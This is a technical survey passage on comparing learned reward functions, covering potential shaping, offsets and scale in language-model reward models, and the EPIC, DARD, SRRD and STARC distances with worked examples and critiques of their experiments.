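If raters never make mistakes, their comparisons give only a ranking. Suppose each episode lasts one step and has three possible outcomes worth 0, 1 and 1.5. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 fit the same comparisons perfectly. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 0.75 under the first set and 5 under the second, so an agent offered the gamble or the middle outcome for certain would choose the middle outcome under the first set and the gamble under the second. Asking people to compare gambles would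 settle this, because preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine everything about the reward that affects how policies are ordered.

The fragments in the table can have any length. This matters because comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every step, which changes both totals by the same amount. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in one that can end, like the cliff grid, it can determine whether the agent finishes at all.

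These results are reassuring as long as the agent stays in the environment where the reward was learned. Of the data in the table, only error-free comparisons can fail to identify an optimal policy there. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data cannot detect S'-redistribution, they place no limit on the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities differ even slightly in a new environment. This problem affects both noisily rational and optimal demonstrations.

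This is a statement about what the data rule out, and a learning algorithm may still choose well among the candidates. On the slippery grid, an algorithm that favours simple rewards would probably choose the one that pays 1 for every landing, and that one transfers correctly. Making the reward depend only on the state and action removes pure S'-redistribution, but it does not remove the problem. The data still cannot distinguish $R(s,a)$ from

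$$R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

and the average in the middle depends on the transition probabilities of the training environment. A better remedy is to collect data in several environments, because a redistribution that goes unnoticed in one will usually show up in another.

### Offsets and scale in language-model rewards

For a reward model that scores whole responses, the harmless changes are simpler. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty. The predictions depend only on score differences, so the offset cancels. In the best policy, the offset multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which disappears when we rescale the probabilities to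 sum to 1:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+f(x))/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

This is potential shaping again, with the prompt $x$ as the state. The response ends the episode in a terminal state with potential 0, so shaping adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the reward of every response to that prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same pair of results for training that rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising distance from a reference model.

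Scaling has a different effect here than in the cliff grid. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same formula for the best policy, in which the reward appears only divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, so multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. The next table uses two responses with a score gap of 2 and $\beta=0.5$.

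| Scores multiplied by | Predicted preference | Effect on the odds in the best policy | Equivalent $\beta$ for the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | × 7.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | × 55 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | × 2,981 | 0.25 |
| 100 | almost 100% | × $10^{174}$ | 0.005 |

All four versions rank every pair of responses identically, so they have the same ranking accuracy on any benchmark. But the policies they produce range from a mild adjustment of the reference model to one that barely depends on it. Replacing a reward model with one whose scores are more spread out effectively weakens the KL penalty, unless the developer rescales the scores or adjusts $\beta$.

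Offsets matter when a method uses the absolute level of a score, as do a filter that keeps only responses scoring above 2 and the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. *KTO* (2024) presents a training method based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. It proves that two reward functions can have the same preferences and optimal policy but assign different values to the outcomes. The method's value function is an S-shaped curve around a reference point. With that point fixed at 0 and the standard logistic curve, scores of 1 and 3 have values of 0.73 and 0.95. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes the values to 0.27 and 0.73, which roughly doubles the difference between them.

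Comparisons across prompts could determine the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the model doesn't require two responses to share a prompt. If they don't, the offsets enter the prediction as $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$ and no longer cancel. Enough comparisons linking the prompts would determine every offset up to one shared constant. These comparisons are difficult to make, because someone would have to decide, for example, whether a recipe answers one question better than a proof answers another.

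Comparisons between two reward models should therefore first remove each prompt's offset, for instance by subtracting the average score over a fixed set of responses. Whether to remove the scale as well depends on how developers will use the model. Scale doesn't matter if they keep the highest-scoring of several responses, but it does if they train with a fixed KL penalty. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ignores scale, so it would be zero between any two of the four rows in the table above.

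## The EPIC distance: comparing reward functions without training a policy

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and observe the policy's behavior. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and see two problems with it. A policy may perform badly because the reward is wrong or because training failed, and rollouts don't distinguish between these causes. A policy can also perform well even though the reward is wrong, as in their example with states A, B and C.

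Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions directly on a set of transitions. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping. It then measures the correlation between the two standard forms, which is unaffected by differences in scale.

### Removing the shaping

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces the reward of every transition with

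$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters are random draws. $S$ and $S'$ come independently from one distribution over states, and $A$ comes from a distribution over actions. The formula is easier to read if we write $m(s)$ for the average reward for leaving state $s$, and $\bar m$ for the average of $m$ over all states:

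$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\bar m.$$

This is potential shaping with $m$ as the potential, followed by a constant shift. Gleave and colleagues explain in their conference slides that this makes the average reward for leaving any state zero.

Suppose a designer has already shaped $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ whose average over states is $\bar\Phi$. Each of the four terms then changes.

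| Term | Change caused by the shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma m(s')$ | $-\gamma\Phi(s') + \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |
| $-m(s)$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
| $-\gamma\bar m$ | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The second term cancels the potential of the state the agent enters, the third cancels the potential of the state it leaves, and the fourth removes the leftover constants. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore have the same canonical form.

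A small example has two states, x and y, a discount factor of 0.5 and uniform sampling. Moving from x to y earns a reward of 1, and every other transition earns 0. The average reward is 0.5 for transitions that start in x, 0 for those that start in y, and 0.25 overall.

| Transition | Reward | $+\gamma m(s')$ | $-m(s)$ | $-\gamma\bar m$ | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
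| x to y | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| y to x | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| y to y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

If we shape this reward with a potential of 0 at x and 2 at y, the four rewards become 0, 2, −2 and −1, which look quite different. The average reward is now 1 for leaving x, −1.5 for leaving y, and −0.25 overall.

| Transition | Reward | $+\gamma m(s')$ | $-m(s)$ | $-\gamma\bar m$ | Canonical reward |
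|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| x to y | 2 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| y to x | −2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| y to y | −1 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The last columns agree exactly.

The cancellation only works if $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution, and this has an awkward consequence. Because the formula pairs states independently, it needs the reward for transitions that can't happen. The harmless reward of a million for an impossible jump in the cliff grid would therefore change the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues accept this on purpose, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. (Later distances use the environment's real transitions instead.)

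They also bound how far one wrong reward can disturb the canonical form. If the reward for a single transition from $u$ to $v$ changes by $\lambda$, the shaping that canonicalisation adds changes by at most $\lambda\,(1+\gamma p_u)\,p_a\,p_v$, where $p_u$, $p_v$ and $p_a$ are the sampling probabilities of the two states and the action. In the two-state example, with one action, a change of 1 can shift the shaping by up to 0.625. With 1,000 equally likely states the bound is about 0.001, so spreading the sampling widely limits the effect of a single error.

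### Correlating the standard forms

The second step compares the canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which the researcher chooses. If $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation, then

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves $\rho$ unchanged. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It rises fastest when the correlation first drops below 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and 0.92 gives 0.2.

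In the two-state example, the EPIC distance between the original reward and its shaped version is 0. Without the first step, the Pearson distance between them is about 0.25.

We next change the original reward so that staying in y also earns 1. The four rewards are now 0, 1, 0 and 1, and their canonical forms are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their correlation with the earlier canonical form is 0.45, so the new reward's EPIC distance is about 0.53 from both the original reward and the shaped version of the original. The raw Pearson distance is 0.46 from the original and 0.50 from the shaped version.

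If the agent can choose its next state, its best policy under the original reward is to alternate between x and y, collecting 1 on every second move. Under the new reward, its best policy is to go to y and stay there. An agent that starts in x and follows the second policy earns 1 under the original reward, compared with 1.33 for alternating, so its regret is 0.33.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that rollouts would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3×3 grid that have the same optimal policy as long as every move goes where the agent intends. When the agent may slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff, which has a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although an agent trained on the non-slippery grid would behave the same way under either.

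EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, can be zero between two different reward functions, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. Researchers can fit a proxy to the true reward once and check that it is within some distance $\epsilon$. A learned reward at distance $d$ from the proxy is then at most $d+\epsilon$ from the true reward.

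Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other instead, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. But such agreement is only weak evidence of correctness when the rewards share a source of error, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models built on the same pretrained network.

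### What a small distance guarantees

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the expected return under $R_A$. For finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The left side is the regret of optimising the wrong reward. On the right, $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the reward. The constant $K$ describes how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies' behaviour. At every time step, each policy's probability of making any given transition must be at most $K$ times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

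The proof has four steps:

1. Divide each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the results, so their average absolute difference is at most $2D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$.
2. A policy's own transitions can inflate that average by a factor of at most $K$, and the discounts sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Each policy's return therefore differs between the two standardised rewards by at most $2K D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$.
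3. $\pi_B$ does at least as well as $\pi_A$ under $R_B$, so the regret is at most the sum of two such differences, one for each policy. This doubles the bound.
4. The canonical form of $R_A$ is at most four times as large as $R_A$ itself, so returning to the original scale multiplies the bound by up to $4\lVert R_A\rVert_2$.

The theorem guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, provided $K$ stays fixed, but the numerical bound is very loose. In the two-state example, the reward depends only on the four pairs of states, each with probability 1/4, so $K=4$. With $\lVert R_A\rVert_2=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the bound is $64\times0.53\approx34$. But every policy that starts in x earns between 0 and 1.33, so the regret can be at most 1.33. The bound improves on this limit only if the distance is below 0.021, which requires a correlation above 0.999.

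Larger problems make this worse. A uniform distribution over all combinations of state, action and next state gives a $K$ of up to $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$, which is 5,776 for the 38 squares an agent can occupy in the cliff grid. Restricting the distribution to the 148 possible moves reduces $K$ to 148. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a distribution that covers plausible transitions broadly and excludes impossible ones.

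In a continuous space, an optimal policy may follow a single line, which has probability zero under a continuous coverage distribution. A reward function could then take any value along the line without affecting the distance. The theorem for continuous spaces therefore also assumes that rewards don't change too abruptly between nearby transitions, and it replaces $K$ with a measure of how far the policy's transitions lie from the coverage distribution.

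Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that some of the theoretical results fail if EPIC's two steps use different distributions. They also object that the bound covers only optimal policies.

A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee any regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee it in every environment. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so the regret is zero even if the learned reward is completely wrong.

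### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues test EPIC against two baselines that they designed themselves, since they found no earlier method that compares rewards directly.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) sums each reward function over episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the resulting returns. Shaping changes an episode's return by an amount that depends on where it starts, so ERC ignores shaping only if every episode starts in the same state. With two starting states, shaping both rewards so that one start has a huge potential makes their returns almost perfectly correlated, and ERC falls towards 0. Shaping them in opposite directions raises ERC towards 1. Two equivalent rewards can therefore have almost any ERC distance.

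Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the scaling and shaping of $R_A$ that bring it closest to $R_B$, then divides the remaining difference by the one obtained when a zero reward replaces $R_A$. It is not symmetric. Suppose an undiscounted problem has two states that the agent never leaves, one reward gives them 0 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 1. Using average absolute differences, NPEC is 0.5 from the first reward to the second and 1 from the second to the first. In most problems, finding the best shaping requires gradient descent, which may stop before reaching it. NPEC should never exceed 1, but the computed values sometimes do.

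The researchers first tried EPIC, ERC and NPEC on a simple task in which an agent on a line has to reach the origin. EPIC correctly gave a distance below 0.001 between a sparse reward and an equivalent shaped version of it. ERC and NPEC gave some equivalent pairs distances of 0.56 and 0.58. The next table shows the resources needed for 25 comparisons on this task.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
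|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples for each step | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples for each step | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
| Training policies on the five rewards (estimate) | 4 hours 6 minutes | not given |

The full version of EPIC is not much faster than training policies on a task this small, because evaluating the reward on every pairing of the two samples takes over a billion evaluations. The quick version is precise enough for most purposes.

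ERC did better than EPIC in one case, involving a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. The EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward was about 0.71, while ERC gave smaller distances when both rewarded movement in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues still warn against relying on ERC alone, because shaping can make its results misleading.

### Learned rewards in a maze

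The researchers tested whether EPIC predicts how trained policies perform in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned a reward in four ways. One network learned from the true reward of each transition (regression), and another learned from comparisons of short trajectories. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a policy learns to imitate an expert while a reward network learns to tell the two apart. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other depended on both the state and the action.

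They then trained new policies on each finished reward, using nine random seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall, so only the reward can carry over to the second maze.

They measured EPIC under three coverage distributions: transitions from a policy that acts at random, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. The table shows the distances from the true reward multiplied by 1,000, and its last two columns give the average true return.

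| Reward used in training | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

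The two rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances produced bad ones. A distance of 0.036 corresponds to a correlation of 0.997 with the true reward. The second AIRL reward is further from the true reward than an unrelated reward is, because its correlation is negative, at about −0.2 under random coverage and −0.7 under expert coverage.

The rollout method could easily have missed this, because the policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards earned −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions those policies make but fail on the different transitions a new policy tries as it learns.

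The table mainly shows that EPIC separates two good rewards from two bad ones, not that it can rank good rewards. In the altered maze, policies trained on the comparison-based reward beat those trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). The comparison-based reward was probably easier to learn from, which a distance from the true reward doesn't measure. Checkpoints from the reward models' training add some support for EPIC, since policy regret fell along with the distance.

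The results also don't compare the learning methods fairly, and the researchers didn't intend them to. AIRL was trained only on expert demonstrations, while regression and preference comparison were trained on fresh samples from a coverage distribution, labelled with the true reward. The distances therefore test the rewards from those two methods on the kind of data used to train them.

EPIC was the least sensitive of the three distances to the choice of coverage. Each learned reward's EPIC distance changed by less than a factor of two across the columns, and the ranking of the four rewards stayed the same. The next table gives the ratio of the state-only AIRL reward's distance to the comparison-based reward's distance.

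| Distance | Ratio, random coverage | Ratio, expert coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2.0 |

EPIC was less reliable under deliberately odd coverage distributions. When the researchers confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, about the value for an unrelated reward. This placed the regression reward behind one of the AIRL rewards. The true reward probably varies little inside the square, so small errors dominate the correlation. The two AIRL rewards swapped ranks when coverage came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The paper's text reports only one change in EPIC's ranking across four odd distributions, but its table shows these two. NPEC's ranking also changed twice.

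### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, called Mirage, to make all these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. The mirage state is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it. An expert policy is also unlikely to reach it, because it is not near the best path to the goal.

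Policies trained on Mirage failed, with an average return of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the altered one, about the same as policies trained on the worst AIRL reward. The table gives Mirage's distance from the true reward, again multiplied by 1,000.

| Distance | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |
| NPEC | 0.68 | 6.30 | 597 |
| ERC | 35.3 | below 0.01 | 166 |

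Under expert coverage, EPIC can't distinguish Mirage from the true reward. Under random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the regression reward, which trained good policies. Mirage's estimated distance of 17 under random coverage has a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 35, presumably because it depends on how often the random policy came near the mirage state. The mixture of the two policies reaches that state much more often, since the expert takes the agent around the wall and the random policy then leads it away from the goal. Under the mixture, Mirage is about as far from the true reward as the state-only AIRL reward is.

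A rough calculation shows why a rare error is hard to detect. Suppose two standardised rewards differ by $h$ on a small fraction $p$ of the coverage distribution and agree elsewhere. Their EPIC distance is then about $\tfrac12 h\sqrt p$. A policy that goes to the faulty region and stays there makes those transitions at least $1/p$ times as often as the coverage distribution does, so $K$ is at least $1/p$.

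| Share of coverage where the rewards differ by 10 | EPIC distance | Smallest possible $K$ | $K$ × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

As the error gets rarer, the distance shrinks but the regret bound grows. Mirage therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and a small distance is reassuring only if $K$ is small too. Computing $K$ requires knowing where the optimal policy for the learned reward goes, which usually means training that policy.

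As Gleave and colleagues argue, any method that only queries a reward, including rollouts, is limited to the transitions it visits, but some methods visit more useful transitions than others. Training a policy on Mirage exposed the fault in both mazes because reinforcement learning steers the policy toward high rewards, much as a search for adversarial edits finds failures that a fixed list of edits misses. The mixture caught this fault because it happened to pass near the mirage state, and it might have missed a similar fault elsewhere.

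### How researchers use EPIC now

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls EPIC the pioneering work on such distances and recommends them when the data include the true rewards. Most of the recent work that uses them has such data. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies vision-language models, which process both images and text, as reward models. In every environment it tested, fine-tuning substantially reduced the EPIC distance between the model's reward and the true one.

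*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to score predictions of how far an agent has progressed towards a goal. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, every state has the same average reward for leaving it, so canonicalisation subtracts a constant and EPIC becomes a function of the ordinary correlation. The benchmark computes the EPIC distance within each trajectory and averages the results. A predictor could therefore score well even if its scale changed from one trajectory to the next, which would matter when comparing trajectories.

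The most informative recent test, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), is less favourable. The paper examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises the code after seeing the results. It measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward that came with the task, for four systems and 14 simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each.

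| Tasks | The systems' rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ten robot-arm tasks (Meta-World) | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Four other tasks (MuJoCo) | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 |

All four systems wrote rewards much closer to the reference than chance, but revision rarely brought them closer. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly between the first round and the fifth in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in ten. A smaller distance also did not generally mean a better policy. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks.

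The two studies compare different ranges of rewards, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the PointMaze results. The PointMaze distances ran from about 0.03 to 0.9, and the clear result was a gap between good and bad rewards. In this study, most of the distances lie in a narrow band, where a correlation is hard to detect. The coverage also came from competent policies, and Mirage looked perfect under that kind of narrow coverage.

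Shaping probably matters too. Each policy had limited training steps and a deliberately modest learning algorithm, so its score depended heavily on how easy the reward was to learn from. Bonuses for partial progress can make a reward easier to learn from, but EPIC ignores any such bonus that amounts to potential shaping.

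## Distances that take the environment's dynamics into account: DARD and STARC

EPIC's canonicalisation pairs states independently, so computing it requires the reward for transitions the agent can never make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. If the reward function is a neural network, its output for such a transition is close to arbitrary, because the training data contain nothing similar. EPIC averages these outputs into the canonical reward of every transition, including the ones the network scores correctly.

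To isolate the problem, they built a reward by hand that equals a shaped version of the true reward on every physically possible transition and returns random noise on the rest. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, policies trained on this reward did as well as policies trained on the true one (an average return of 83.4 against 82.4). Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for two unrelated rewards.

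### Sampling next states from a transition model

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the four terms of EPIC's formula but draws the states differently:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state the agent might reach by taking a random action in $s$, and $S''$ is one it might reach by taking a random action in $s'$. A transition model $T$, either a simulator or a trained network, supplies both. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards, as EPIC does.

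Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes the four terms as follows, and the changes sum to zero.

| Term | Change caused by the shaping |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma R(s',A,S'')$ | $\gamma^2\Phi(S'') - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-R(s,A,S')$ | $-\gamma\Phi(S') + \Phi(s)$ |
| $-\gamma R(S',A,S'')$ | $-\gamma^2\Phi(S'') + \gamma\Phi(S')$ |

This works for any transition model, even an inaccurate one, so model errors can't make a reward and its shaped copy look different.

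The fourth term is a compromise because it pairs a state reachable from $s$ with a state reachable from $s'$, and the agent may be unable to get from one to the other in one step. For a single step up in the cliff grid, for example, the term includes a move of two squares. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such transitions are still much closer to real ones than those EPIC uses.

### Which learned rewards DARD ranks correctly

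The researchers trained reward networks in Reacher and in Bouncing Balls, where a ball must reach a goal without hitting other moving balls. One network learned by regression on the shaped true reward of each transition, another learned from comparisons of trajectories, and a third learned by regression on shuffled pairs of states like the ones EPIC samples. They trained a policy on each reward and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The table gives distances from the true reward in Reacher, multiplied by 1,000, with coverage from a policy that acts at random.

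| Reward used in training | EPIC | DARD | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Hand-built, noise on impossible transitions | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled pairs | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

EPIC places the comparison-based reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, even though the policy trained on the comparison-based reward earns less than half as much. DARD correctly places the regression reward closer. The shuffled network, whose training data include the jumps that EPIC uses, has a small EPIC distance, which supports the proposed explanation.

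The EPIC result is better described as a failure to separate the two rewards than as a reversal, because the gap of 17 is only about 1.5 standard errors, while DARD's gap of 14 is nearly five. DARD orders the rewards, but its distances are not proportional to the loss in return. Its distance rises by about a quarter from the regression reward to the comparison-based one, while the return falls by 60%. In Bouncing Balls, the comparison-based reward has a larger DARD distance (0.11), but its policy's return is only 10% lower than that of the policy trained on the regression reward. A DARD value from one task is therefore a poor guide to what the same value would mean in another.

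Two learned rewards in each of two tasks are limited evidence for a general claim. Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards for Reacher by varying the weights on distance to the target, size of movement and a bonus for arriving. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns, but both depended heavily on whether the arrival bonus was positive or negative.

### Where DARD is unreliable

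DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Its formula subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, so if two neighbouring transitions have true rewards of −5.00 and −5.01 and the network's errors are around 0.02, most of what remains is error. PointMaze, the maze task from the EPIC experiments, has this property, and the regression reward's DARD distance there was 0.20 with random coverage and 0.48 with expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

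They had altered Reacher for the same reason, lengthening its time steps and adding the arrival bonus. In Bouncing Balls, they gave the reward networks input features that they knew would produce bad values for impossible transitions. Both choices are reasonable for demonstrating a mechanism, but they make the tests favour DARD.

The transition model can hide differences between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its data. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions may then look equivalent, unless the transitions used for the comparison include collisions. A milder version occurred in Reacher with expert coverage. The learned transition model predicted arm positions too far from the target, where rewards are easier to predict, and the comparison-based reward's distance dropped from 0.25 to 0.21.

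DARD also relies on the environment behaving the same way after deployment. The hand-built reward with noise on impossible transitions has a DARD distance of zero, but it would be useless if a change in the physics made those transitions possible. Wulfe and colleagues accept that this possibility can justify EPIC's large distance.

### Comparing rewards known on only a few transitions

Sometimes the only data available is a log of transitions and their rewards, and the reward function can't be evaluated on other transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that this makes canonicalisation less accurate too. The usual estimate adds up the available rewards and divides by the number of rewards the formula requires, so a missing reward counts as zero. If half the transitions out of $s'$ are missing, the estimate cancels only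 half of that state's potential.

They measured the effect in an environment with eight states, using randomly shaped copies of one reward. With all transitions present, EPIC gave the same canonical reward for each copy. The canonical reward's standard deviation across copies rose to 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and to 7.4 with 77% missing, compared with an unshaped reward of 1.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses eight terms. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward of moving from $X$ to $Y$, where each can be a single state or a set of states. The canonical reward is then

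$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {} & R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4) \\ & + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big] + \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$ in the log, and $S_2$ those that follow $s$, leaving out terminal states. $S_3$ contains every state in which a logged transition starts, and $S_4$ every state in which one ends. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The first line combines DARD's use of nearby transitions with EPIC's average over the whole sample. Alone, it would still contain the average potentials of $S_1$ to $S_4$, which the second line cancels. Six of the eight terms use only pairs in which one state actually follows the other, which are the pairs most likely to be in the log.

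The paper also proves upper bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. The bounds are $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest reward. I don't think this theorem is good evidence for SRRD. The remaining shaping can be as large as $2M$ for all three methods, and the proof divides it by $Z$ times the number of terms still in use, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. Adding terms therefore lowers the bound whether or not it lowers the actual error. The authors concede that the order may not hold in practice.

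The experiments are more convincing. On a 20×20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, the researchers compared samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with far fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the samples never covered more than 10% of the conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than no canonicalisation.

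A distance that was always zero would pass that test, but SRRD can also tell different rewards apart. The researchers identified which of several agents a reward belonged to by finding the labelled rewards most similar to it. They tested seven settings, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its average lead over each was just under 4 percentage points. Part of that lead comes from rewards to which the researchers had added random shaping. The experiments did not measure regret, and identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret.

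### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

EPIC, DARD and SRRD all try to remove potential shaping, but S'-redistribution also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues built Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances, to remove both. Each member follows three steps:

1. Canonicalise: apply a linear function $c$ that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
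2. Normalise: divide $c(R)$ by its size under some norm, which removes positive scaling. (A reward that canonicalises to zero stays at zero.)
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

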